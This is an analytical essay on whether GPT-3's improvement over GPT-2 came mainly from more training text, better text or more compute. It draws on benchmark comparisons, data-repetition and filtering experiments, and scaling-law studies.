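Training text accounts for a larger share of the gain in translation than in the other tasks. Radford and colleagues found only 10 MB of French in WebText, while about 7 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English. GPT-3 Medium, with less than a quarter of GPT-2's parameters, scored 25.5, more than double GPT-2's result. GPT-3 Small, trained on the same French, scored only 5.0, so the benefit of the French text also depended on model size. That benefit came from the kind of text, since 300 billion more tokens of English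 would not have taught GPT-2 French.

GPT-3 XL answered 17 more Winograd questions correctly than GPT-2, but the test has only 273 questions, so the gap is uncertain.

The size of the gain on LAMBADA depends heavily on how GPT-2 is scored. Language models often continue the passage with a sensible word that could not end the sentence. Radford and colleagues therefore added a filter that stops the model from answering with very common words, which raised GPT-2's score from 52.7 to 63.2 percent, the figure in their main table. GPT-3 XL's 63.6 percent is only 0.4 points higher than the filtered score, and using that score reduces the first step's share of the gain from 46 percent to 3. Brown and colleagues describe such filters as an earlier partial remedy, and instead use worked examples to show the model that it should end the sentence. The unfiltered score is therefore the fairer comparison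 for GPT-3 without examples.

The models also generated their CoQA answers differently. GPT-2 chose the most likely token at each step, while GPT-3 used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and picks the best. This probably helped GPT-3. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 XL's score depends on how many examples it is given. It answers 4.4 percent of questions correctly with none and 5.4 percent with one, hardly better than GPT-2.

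### Both generations in one test program

Testing both models on the same questions, with the same program and scoring method, removes much of this problem. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, has such a program, called the evaluation harness. Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, the description page for one of the group's models, includes harness results for GPT-2.

The sizes of the GPT-3 models are less certain. OpenAI sold access to models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without giving their sizes. EleutherAI ran them through the harness and found that their scores were close to those published for the GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, in that order. A later forum post, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI list that pairs Babbage with "GPT-3 1B". The poster doubted this,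 having seen 6.7 billion elsewhere, but Babbage's 62.4 percent on LAMBADA is far below the 70.3 percent of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. OpenAI may also have adjusted the models it sold, so they may differ from those in the paper.

| Test | GPT-2 | Babbage | Davinci | Share of the gain reached by Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.2% | 62.4% | 74.8% | 47% |
| PIQA | 70.8% | 75.5% | 80.4% | 49% |
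| HellaSwag | 50.9% | 54.5% | 78.1% | 13% |
| Winogrande | 59.4% | 59.0% | 70.2% | −4% |

(PIQA asks about everyday physics, HellaSwag asks for the best ending to a story or set of instructions, and Winogrande is a harder version of Winograd.)

The harness results confirm the unfiltered reading of LAMBADA. If we use the loss on the last word instead of the percentage correct, Babbage's share is 51 percent. But on HellaSwag and Winogrande, nearly all the improvement came with the larger model.

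A smaller GPT-3 model can match GPT-2 on some tests. Ada, with about 350 million parameters, equals GPT-2 on LAMBADA (51.6 percent) and nearly equals it on PIQA (70.5 percent). On those two tests, the new text and the other changes that came with it helped about as much as quadrupling the parameters. On HellaSwag they helped about as much as doubling the parameters, judging by the published score of the 760-million-parameter model. On Winogrande they didn't help.

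The range from −4 to 49 percent is too wide for us to choose between the scaling laws, whose estimates for text alone ran from 11 to about 60 percent. The comparison is also inexact, because the scaling laws' estimates are shares of a fall in loss, while most of the figures here are shares of a rise in correct answers.

### What else changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3 XL

The length of GPT-2's training run is the largest unknown. GPT-3 XL used between about 2 and 25 times as much compute as GPT-2, depending on that length. Training GPT-2 for longer on the same pages would have brought its performance closer to GPT-3 XL's, so the comparison overstates the gain from new text.

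GPT-3's longer context works in the same direction on some tests, because it leaves room for more worked examples and longer conversations. This could matter for Natural Questions, translation and CoQA, but it probably makes little difference for the short questions in the harness.

Overlap between the test questions and the training text probably favours GPT-3 too. Radford and colleagues found little overlap on LAMBADA, and removing the overlapping passages lowered GPT-2's filtered score only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. For GPT-3, a bug left some test material in the training text, including a significant minority of LAMBADA, though Brown and colleagues judged the effect on the score negligible. Any benefit would raise the scores of both GPT-3 XL and the full model, so it would appear mainly in the first step, unless the larger model memorises much more.

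The effect of the new mixture is harder to predict. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and 16 percent of GPT-3's training text came from books, which may be why the gap is so large on that test. *The Pile* (2021) compares models trained on equal 40 GB samples, about the size of WebText. The model trained on raw Common Crawl scored 43.8 percent on LAMBADA, and the one trained on the Pile, a mixed collection that EleutherAI assembled, scored 50.1 percent. So the choice of text can change this score by six points even when the amount is the same. But GPT-3's mixture could also have lowered a small model's scores. Sixty percent of it was filtered Common Crawl, which may be worse than the pages Reddit users had picked, and the foreign-language text took up capacity without helping on English tests. This might explain why Babbage did no better than GPT-2 on Winogrande.

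GPT-3 XL is also about 16 percent smaller than GPT-2, so the comparison slightly understates the effect of the new text. Most of the differences, however, inflate the gain from the first step. Its share is better read as a rough upper limit on what more text alone would have done for GPT-2 than as an estimate, though a poorer mixture of text may have hidden some of the benefit.

### Open models of similar size

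A much larger corpus did not guarantee a better model at about GPT-2's size, since scores can also differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the amount of text. GPT-Neo, another group's open copy of GPT-3's design, has a version with 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on the Pile, which at 825 GB is about twenty times as large as WebText. Hugging Face lists the model's training compute as 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 2.5 times GPT-2's if GPT-2 saw 131 billion tokens. GPT-Neo beats GPT-2 by 6 points on LAMBADA and matches it on PIQA, but trails it by 2 points on HellaSwag and by more than 4 on Winogrande.

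Comparison with the Megatron models, which were trained on 174 GB of text, suggests a larger role for the training text. Increasing Megatron's size from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion parameters raised its LAMBADA score from 61.7 to 66.5 percent. GPT-3 reached 67.1 percent with only 2.7 billion parameters and less compute than the larger Megatron. But each developer reported its own scores, and the filter used in testing GPT-2 changed its score by more than 10 points, so a difference of this size between papers is weak evidence.

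GPT-Neo also trails Babbage by 4 to 6 points on all four harness tests. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the same text, the Pile, comes within 2.5 points of Curie on every test. So unless the Pile suits large models better than small ones, GPT-Neo's lower scores are more likely to come from some detail of how it was built and trained than from its text. Two models of the same size, each trained on plenty of text, can therefore differ by about 5 points. Of Babbage's leads over GPT-2, only the 11 points on LAMBADA are clearly more than that, since the leads on PIQA and HellaSwag are 4.7 and 3.6 points.

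## What happens with much text and little compute, or much compute and little text?

If a data overhang lay behind GPT-3, neither more text nor more compute should have helped much alone. OpenAI increased both at once, but other researchers have tried each extreme. In 2007, a team at Google used very little compute to build a language model from about 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The model made translations moderately better. At the other extreme, neural networks trained repeatedly on the same small collection of text do surprisingly well at first, then stop improving, and eventually get worse. Since 2025, better training methods have let them improve further before this happens.

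### Counting words in trillions of tokens

The simplest language models only count. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often it followed the same few words in the training text:

P(next word | previous words) = count(previous words + next word) / count(previous words)

If "salt and" occurs 1,000 times and "pepper" follows it 600 times, the model gives "pepper" a probability of 0.6 after "salt and". If the previous words never occur together, the model drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter sequence, which is called backing off. Building such a model takes little more than sorting and counting.

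*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described the Google model. The translation system proposed sentences, and the language model helped it choose the most natural one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) reports that translation scores in this period rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling of the text raised scores by the same amount.

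Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, counted n-grams in 975 billion English tokens from Common Crawl, the archive that later supplied most of GPT-3's corpus. That is about four times as much text as GPT-3 trained on, excluding repeats. Adding their n-gram models to existing translation systems raised BLEU by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on the language pair.

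For English to Spanish, they also varied the amount of text. The first 50 million lines of web text raised the score from 35.8 to 36.3, and 1.3 billion lines raised it to 37.7. After the first 50 million lines, each doubling of the text added about 0.3 points, but only about 0.1 on the next year's test. Even these gains may be overstated, because some of the test sentences may have been in the crawl.

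The extra text had a larger effect on the loss. On English news, perplexity per word was 93.8 for a combination of smaller, cleaner collections and 58.6 for the Common Crawl model, a difference in loss of 0.47 nats. That is close to the 0.56 nats between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, though the count models started from a much higher loss. But the Common Crawl model predicts each word from only the four previous words, so it can't use a passage or a set of worked examples, no matter how much text it is built from.

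Buck and colleagues used very little computation to build a model from 535 billion tokens, taking 8.2 days on one machine. Even if that machine had done a trillion useful operations per second, the total would be about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/1,700 of the estimate for GPT-2.

### Why trillions of tokens were not enough

A count model learns nothing about one sequence from another, so seeing "the red bicycle" a thousand times does not help it predict "the green bicycle". GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Nearly all of them are missing from any collection of text, and doubling the text adds only a tiny fraction of the missing ones.

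The count models were also large. Buck and colleagues' English model held about 500 billion different n-grams, nearly three times the number of parameters in GPT-3. But a count model mostly stores each sequence separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for every sequence, so what it learns from one can improve its predictions for another.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on how many previous tokens an n-gram model can match. Its program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training text, and counts which tokens followed it. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens and tested the method using a 360-billion-token part of that index, after removing documents that overlapped with the test text. The program predicted 47 percent of next tokens correctly, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model built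 from the same text. When it could match at least 15 previous tokens, it was right more than 75 percent of the time.

This is surprisingly good for a method that does no learning in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues found that the method was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but not at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. It also often gives the correct token a probability of zero, which makes the average loss infinite, so they did not report a perplexity for the method alone. Mixing its predictions with those of a neural network cut the network's perplexity by up to 73 percent. The text therefore contains useful information that even large networks had not learned, but counting recovers only some of it.

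### Was it the method or the compute?

These comparisons change the method as well as the compute. Brants and colleagues could not have used GPT-3's compute on their model, because its training is finished once the program has counted everything in the text. So the experiments show that a huge amount of text was not enough on its own, but they don't show that compute was the missing part. The method may have mattered too, since the gap between 29 and 47 percent came from using the same text differently. Translation methods also changed, and Saphra and colleagues write that neural networks "abruptly ended" a decade of growth in the older systems.

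GPT-3 Small is a cleaner case because it uses the same method as the full GPT-3. Its training used about 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations, around a fifth of the estimate for GPT-2, but 25 times as much distinct text. Yet it scored 10 points below GPT-2 on LAMBADA without the filter. Because it is also much smaller than GPT-2, this result doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of model size, but it does show that more text did not make up for having less of both.

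### Training on the same text thousands of times

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) tested the opposite extreme, much compute and little text, on Google's T5 model. T5 learns to fill in missing stretches of text, then receives further training on each task. The experiment kept the model at about 220 million parameters and the training run at 34 billion tokens, but repeated smaller and smaller portions of the text collection. Compute therefore stayed the same, and only the number of unique tokens changed.

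| Unique tokens | Passes | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 1 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |
| No general training | – | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |

(GLUE and SuperGLUE are averages over several language tests, and SQuAD asks questions about a passage.)

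Removing 98 percent of the text, which left 537 million tokens, made almost no difference. The model scored slightly lower on GLUE and slightly higher on the other two benchmarks, and differences this small are close to the variation between identical runs. Training on only 8 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, still produced 59 percent of the full collection's gain on GLUE and 34 percent of its gain on SuperGLUE.

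These results suggest that compute with little text achieves more than text with little compute. But T5 was small and, unlike GPT-3, it was trained further on each task before being tested, which gave it another chance to learn. The amount of text also matters relative to the size of the model. With 537 million tokens, T5 had 2.4 unique tokens per parameter. GPT-2 had about 6.7 in WebText and probably went through it far fewer than T5's 64 times, so the experiment supports the view that GPT-2 was not short of text. GPT-3 would have had 0.06 unique tokens per parameter on WebText. That is between the ratios in the two bottom rows for T5, where the scores had clearly fallen, although GPT-3 would have needed only 30 passes instead of thousands.

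### Ten times the text for RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, a Google model that also learns by guessing hidden words. *RoBERTa* (2019) used BERT's larger design, with 355 million parameters, to separate the effects of more text and longer training. The researchers first trained it for 100,000 steps on 16 GB of text, then for the same number of steps on 160 GB, and then for more steps on the 160 GB.

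| Text | Steps | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| 160 GB | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| 160 GB | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| 160 GB | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

(SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive.)

Ten times as much text added 0.3 or 0.4 points on each test, and five times as much training then added another 0.8 to 1.7. More text therefore accounted for 19 to 27 percent of the total gain on these tests.

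This share, too, depends on the order in which text and training steps were increased. The table has no run with 16 GB and 500,000 steps, so it can't show how much of the later gain required the larger collection. At about 4.2 bytes per token, 100,000 steps was already more than a hundred passes through the 16 GB, and 500,000 would have been more than five hundred. If the smaller collection had stopped helping by then, training without the extra text would have lost much more than 27 percent of the gain. The new text was also more varied, adding news and web pages to books and Wikipedia, so even the first gain may not be due to quantity.

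Repeating text was probably less harmful for RoBERTa than it would have been for a GPT model. RoBERTa's training program hides different words each time it repeats a text, so the task changes slightly, whereas the task for GPT-2 and GPT-3 was the same on every pass.

### Larger models on pieces of WebText2

The closest early evidence for GPT models comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models of different sizes on subsets of WebText2, the enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. The smallest subset had about 20 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the collection. They ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to discourage memorising.

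When text was plentiful, the loss kept falling as the models grew, but on a small piece of the text it eventually levelled off. Under the formula in the worked example above, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens is so close to this limit that unlimited parameters would lower its loss by less than 0.01 nats. The formula did not fit the results for the 20-million-token piece, where one pass through the text took only about 40 updates.

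These runs are also the source of the rule that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times the text. In full, it gives the text needed to keep the penalty no larger than the random variation between runs:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For GPT-2, this comes to about 31 billion tokens, three times the size of WebText. For GPT-3, it is about a trillion, over three times as many as the model was trained on. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 underfit WebText, which is consistent with the rule because the rule applies to models trained until they stop improving, and OpenAI stopped GPT-2 earlier. But the rule suggests that the amount of text would soon have mattered if training had continued. For GPT-3, the rule is an extrapolation, because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model in these runs.

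### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

All of these researchers chose fairly ordinary training settings. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, a fiftieth of WebText, and tried to reach the lowest possible loss on held-out pages.

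The usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model soon failed. After too many passes over it, the loss began to rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

Kim and colleagues then changed the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise individual pages. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1, which they trace to the GPT-3 paper. When they tuned the weight decay and the number of passes for each model size, larger models always did better. Muennighoff and colleagues had expected stronger regularisation to prevent the harm from repetition, and it did so here in models with up to 140 times as many parameters per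 token as the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Models that start from different random parameters learn partly different things, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any one model. Beyond a certain total size, several smaller models did better than a single large one.

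Kim and colleagues converted these gains into how much more text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, with an estimated loss of 3.17.

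If each of the ensemble's five models went through the text 16 times, as the paper's rule for choosing the settings implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is a ninth of the estimate for GPT-2, with 2 percent as much text.

The method has been tested on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to the results and found that, as text is added, the three approaches improve at nearly the same rate, so the advantage should persist with more text. They call this analysis preliminary because each point on the curves for the better methods is itself an extrapolation.

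The advantage also appeared when the researchers further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. A single model trained on the 4 billion tokens reached only 35.8 percent, even with better settings and repeated text.

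### The 2026 follow-ups

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the weight decay result with 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, stronger weight decay and retuned settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 nats without any new text. They then also trained models to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random, which lowered the loss by a further 0.006 nats for their smallest model and about 0.03 for their two largest. They estimate that this addition helps about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text.

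They also found that the loss caused by having less text grew with the size of the model, which matters more for how much credit text deserves. They trained models of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, all with strong weight decay. Under the additive Chinchilla law, the loss from having less text should have been the same for every size. A law in which the effect of text depends on model size fitted these runs better, and Kim and colleagues' runs too. The interaction is therefore not just a result of poor training settings that let large models memorise small collections. Better methods reduce the need for text, but a shortage of it still raises a large model's loss more than a small one's.

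Researchers have not settled on one way to deal with a shortage of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats regularisation and ensembling as competing methods to its own, which trains a model on other material before natural language.

### How short of text was OpenAI in 2019 and 2020?

GPT-2 had little to gain from more text, as far as these experiments show. But a GPT-3 trained only on WebText, with 2020's usual weight decay of 0.1, might well have begun to memorise its training pages, as Kim and colleagues' larger models did. Better methods could have prevented much of that. Researchers had already used such methods, including weight decay, dropout and ensembles, for years on small collections like the Penn Treebank.

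If the best of these gains had applied to WebText, its 10 billion tokens would have been worth about 52 billion, only about a fifth of the unique text that GPT-3 saw. Repeated passes would have made up some of the difference. If we put 52 billion unique tokens into the repeated-text formula instead of 10 billion, the penalty for keeping GPT-3 on WebText falls from 0.199 nats to about 0.06, or from 64 to 20 percent of the gain over GPT-2. With the 2.09-fold gain from a single model, the penalty is about 0.12 nats, or 40 percent of the gain over GPT-2.

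These are rough figures, and probably too favourable to WebText. They combine a formula for ordinary training with a multiplier that Kim and colleagues measured on much smaller collections, and the fivefold gain assumes unlimited compute. GPT-3 trained on WebText would also have had 17.5 parameters per unique token, while Kim and colleagues tested at most 7 and Xu and colleagues at most 14.

Still, how much of the gain would have been lost without the extra text depends heavily on how well OpenAI would have used WebText alone. A shortage of text that removes 64 percent of the gain under one training method may remove less than half as much under a better one. OpenAI had little reason to look for that method in 2020, because an ensemble of five models of GPT-3's size would have taken about five times as much compute as any run it had described, and Common Crawl was free to download.

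## Was it more text or better text?

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI kept only about 1.3 percent of the text they took from Common Crawl after filtering it. Filtering determined both the amount and quality of GPT-3's new text, so any benefit from the new corpus could have come from either.

The evidence suggests that the amount of text mattered more than its quality in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI built most of the new corpus by filtering the crawl for pages that resembled WebText and a few other trusted collections. It ended up with far more text of roughly the same kind, plus books and Wikipedia. Experiments with newer corpora show that better text can improve a model as much as a twelvefold increase in compute, but OpenAI had nothing like those corpora in 2020.

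### One change of corpus, two effects

Data quality means how much a given number of tokens improves a model on a chosen test. To raise it, Brown and colleagues kept pages that resembled the trusted collections, removed documents that nearly duplicated others, and added some of the trusted collections. The first two steps remove text and the third adds it, so each step changes the amount of text as well as its quality.

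Comparing the two models' losses on their own training text would not help, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on one page copied a million times would soon have a loss near zero and be useless. A model trained on words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 could never get below 9.2 nats per word.

Researchers can test both models on the same text instead, but then the answer depends on which text they pick. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the pages. They trained more than 2,000 models on these versions and fitted a Chinchilla-type law to each version. When they ranked the 14 filtered versions by any one of the fitted constants, the rankings for different test texts agreed only moderately,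 with average correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. The choice of test text also matters for GPT-2 and GPT-3. *The Pile* reports that both models do poorly on many of its components, which include kinds of text that WebText seldom covers.

The simplest way to include text quality in a scaling law is to count a token of good text as, say, two tokens of poor text. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, included a single quality term in the Chinchilla law and tested it by adding controlled amounts of noise to the training text. The loss changed predictably, and moderate noise did little harm.

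Switching to another corpus has a more complicated effect than adding noise. Ardalani and colleagues found that their filters changed every constant in the law, including both exponents and the coefficient for model size. How much text from one corpus it takes to match a given amount from another therefore depends on the size of the model and the length of the run, and which corpus is better can change with scale.

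Some of their reported gains are also hard to believe. Removing exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text, yet they project that this cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold. Their fitted laws put the loss of an ideal predictor at 0.50 nats before deduplication and 0.05 after it, compared with 1.7 or 1.8 in the Chinchilla law. Such low values suggest that the fits are unreliable for very large runs, which is where the hundredfold reduction appears.

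### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly data?

Surveys like the one by Ho and colleagues include the effects of better text and better methods in the same efficiency terms. In a 2025 essay, an AI researcher argued that a large part of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress, at least for the preceding three years or so.

The essay compares Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two models have nearly the same design, but Qwen3 is far better. The author attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training text, which was larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. The author also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would be substantially worse than GPT-4 if it were trained on GPT-3's kind of text, even with the same number of tokens.

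The argument is plausible, but the author concedes that it rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. Nobody has released the GPT-4-sized model. Qwen3's corpus was bigger and better than Llama 2's, so we can't tell from that comparison whether size or quality mattered.

Gundlach and colleagues left part of the measured progress unexplained, but that is not evidence that this part came from data. Fogelson, a coauthor, has since written in a forum comment that they do not claim data must account for it.

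The essay proposes training models with an old and a new recipe, each on an old and a new corpus, using the same compute. This could settle where the gains come from.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Researchers published a larger version of that experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one open model recipe, meaning the architecture and training procedure, and then trained every recipe on every corpus. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, the reproduction of WebText, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

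The experiment had five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. At each budget, the researchers used the loss to look for the best balance between model size and training tokens, which is fair because it only compares models trained on the same corpus. To compare different corpora, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

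For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe helped as much as multiplying compute by 3.7. These compute-equivalent gains average about 1.51-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from recipes.

The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, based on the full grid of 49 scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds or subtracts a fixed number of points accounts for 88 percent of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12 percent includes any interaction between recipe and corpus, along with the noise from training each combination only once.

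The gains look less independent when we express them as compute. If they were independent, combining the newest corpus with the newest recipe would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. The researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, data's share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) is 92 percent when we change the corpus first and 52 percent when we change it last. Data accounts for at least half either way, but its share again depends on the order of the changes.

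This is an interaction between the corpus and the recipe. The grid doesn't test whether the amount of text interacts with the size of the model.

The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText despite being about twenty times larger, a result that matters a good deal for the early GPT models. This did not surprise the researchers, because the Pile's 22 sources include medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, while the ten tests mostly concern ordinary English of the kind found on web pages. They had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's compute-equivalent gain, so that figure is uncertain. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where its size would start to matter.

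They list several other limits. They could not tune every setting, and the results depend on which recipe and corpus represent each year. Small runs may also understate the value of the recipes, because many improvements to architecture and training exist to keep very large runs stable, and small runs don't need them. But small runs could overstate the value of clean text, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad pages and so may benefit more from clean text than large models do.

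### No corpus ran out

The grid can tell us about the kind of text, but it says almost nothing about the supply. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio under the refitted Chinchilla law, C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes C ≈ 120 × N², so for the largest budget

N ≈ √(10¹⁹ / 120) ≈ 290 million parameters

D ≈ 20 × 290 million ≈ 5.8 billion tokens

OpenWebText, the smallest corpus, has about 9 billion tokens. Even the largest runs would have used less than two thirds of it, and each run in the 49-cell grid only about 3.2 billion tokens. Since no run would have used up its corpus, a corpus with a trillion tokens could have an advantage over one with 9 billion only because of the pages it contained.

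The best ratio varies from one corpus to another, so some runs may have used more tokens than this. But at 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget in the experiment, a run has to repeat OpenWebText only if it uses more than 49 tokens per parameter, and the first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model would reach four passes through OpenWebText at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 39 times the experiment's largest budget. GPT-3 used about 31,500 times the experiment's largest budget.

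So the twelvefold gain came from better text, with the amount held fixed. It is good evidence that quality can matter a great deal, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-3 needed more text than WebText contained.

### How good was a filter like GPT-3's?

A 2024 comparison of web corpora used much larger models. The team that built DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public corpus, trained models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, with the same recipe throughout. They also tried several versions of a filter that keeps the 10 percent of pages most similar to a chosen set of examples:

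| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Top 10%, most like OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |
| Top 10%, most like Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Top 10%, most like a mix resembling GPT-3's references | 37.5 |
| Top 10%, most like instructions and simple explanations | 41.0 |

(The score combines 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. OpenWebText2 is an open counterpart to WebText2. The filters all selected from the team's own reproduction of RefinedWeb.)

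The finished DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1, which is 7.2 points more than RefinedWeb. Doubling its training run from 140 billion to 280 billion tokens, which also doubled the compute, added 4.8 points. Falcon, a model of the same size, matched the 44.1 but was trained on a trillion tokens. Its training recipe was also different, so the text doesn't explain all of the sevenfold difference in tokens.

The kind of filter that OpenAI used did poorly in this comparison. Selecting pages similar to GPT-3's references scored only 0.6 points above RefinedWeb, and selecting for OpenWebText2 alone scored 2.2 points below it. The team lacked the compute to measure properly how much scores vary between identical runs, so the 0.6-point difference may mean nothing. The comparison may also understate the benefit of OpenAI's filter, because simple rules had already removed most of the rubbish from these pages,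 which left less for a classifier to do.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested GPT-3's filtering method on the raw crawl. A simple classifier scores each page by how much it resembles OpenWebText2. The program draws a random threshold for each page and keeps the page if the threshold is higher than one minus its score, so some low-scoring pages survive. By changing the distribution of the thresholds, Gao made six training sets that discarded between 41 and 93 percent of the crawl. Each contained 40 GB after filtering, about the size of WebText, so only the kind of text changed. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each.

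Average accuracy over 13 tests rose with mild filtering and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every test, the strictest filter was not the best. Gao attributes this to the classifier scoring text by its resemblance to one collection, which is only a rough measure of quality. The share of text resembling books dropped sharply once the filter discarded more than about 60 percent of the crawl. Scores on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, fell at a somewhat stricter setting.

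OpenAI discarded about 98.7 percent of the crawled text, well beyond the strictest setting Gao tried. Filtering this strictly may have made the crawl portion of GPT-3's corpus worse than a milder filter would have. But Gao doesn't expect the exact thresholds to hold for other classifiers, and OpenAI separately added two collections of books, which would have restored much of what the filter removed.

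The sources added to GPT-3's crawl probably helped. When the DCLM-Baseline team drew a third of the training text from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, models trained on three more loosely filtered corpora gained between 1.4 and 2.2 points, while the model trained on DCLM-Baseline lost 1.2. GPT-3's crawl was presumably closer to the looser corpora, given the filter results described above.

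### With enough compute, no filter

All of these comparisons gave the models plenty of text. Filtering has a drawback when text runs short, because the model repeats the remaining pages instead of training on the discarded ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that not filtering at all worked best when compute was not a constraint.

The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered crawl and applied five filters. The mildest kept 50 percent of the tokens, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13 percent, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1 percent. They then trained models of increasing size on each version for increasing numbers of passes, tuning the weight decay along the way. They compared all the models by their average loss on the same three other collections of text.

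With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on most of the filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the training text. These hurt small models, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. A shuffled page about France still contains the word "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently use that. Mohri and colleagues expect well-written false statements to do harm, but in a brief search of Common Crawl, pages supporting the correct answer to a test question far outnumbered those contradicting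 it.

Unfiltered text needs more compute to overtake filtered text as the collection grows. In tests with a billion-parameter model, it overtook the best possible result from RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that overtaking would take around 10³⁰ operations, about three million times GPT-3's compute. They still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is the limiting factor.

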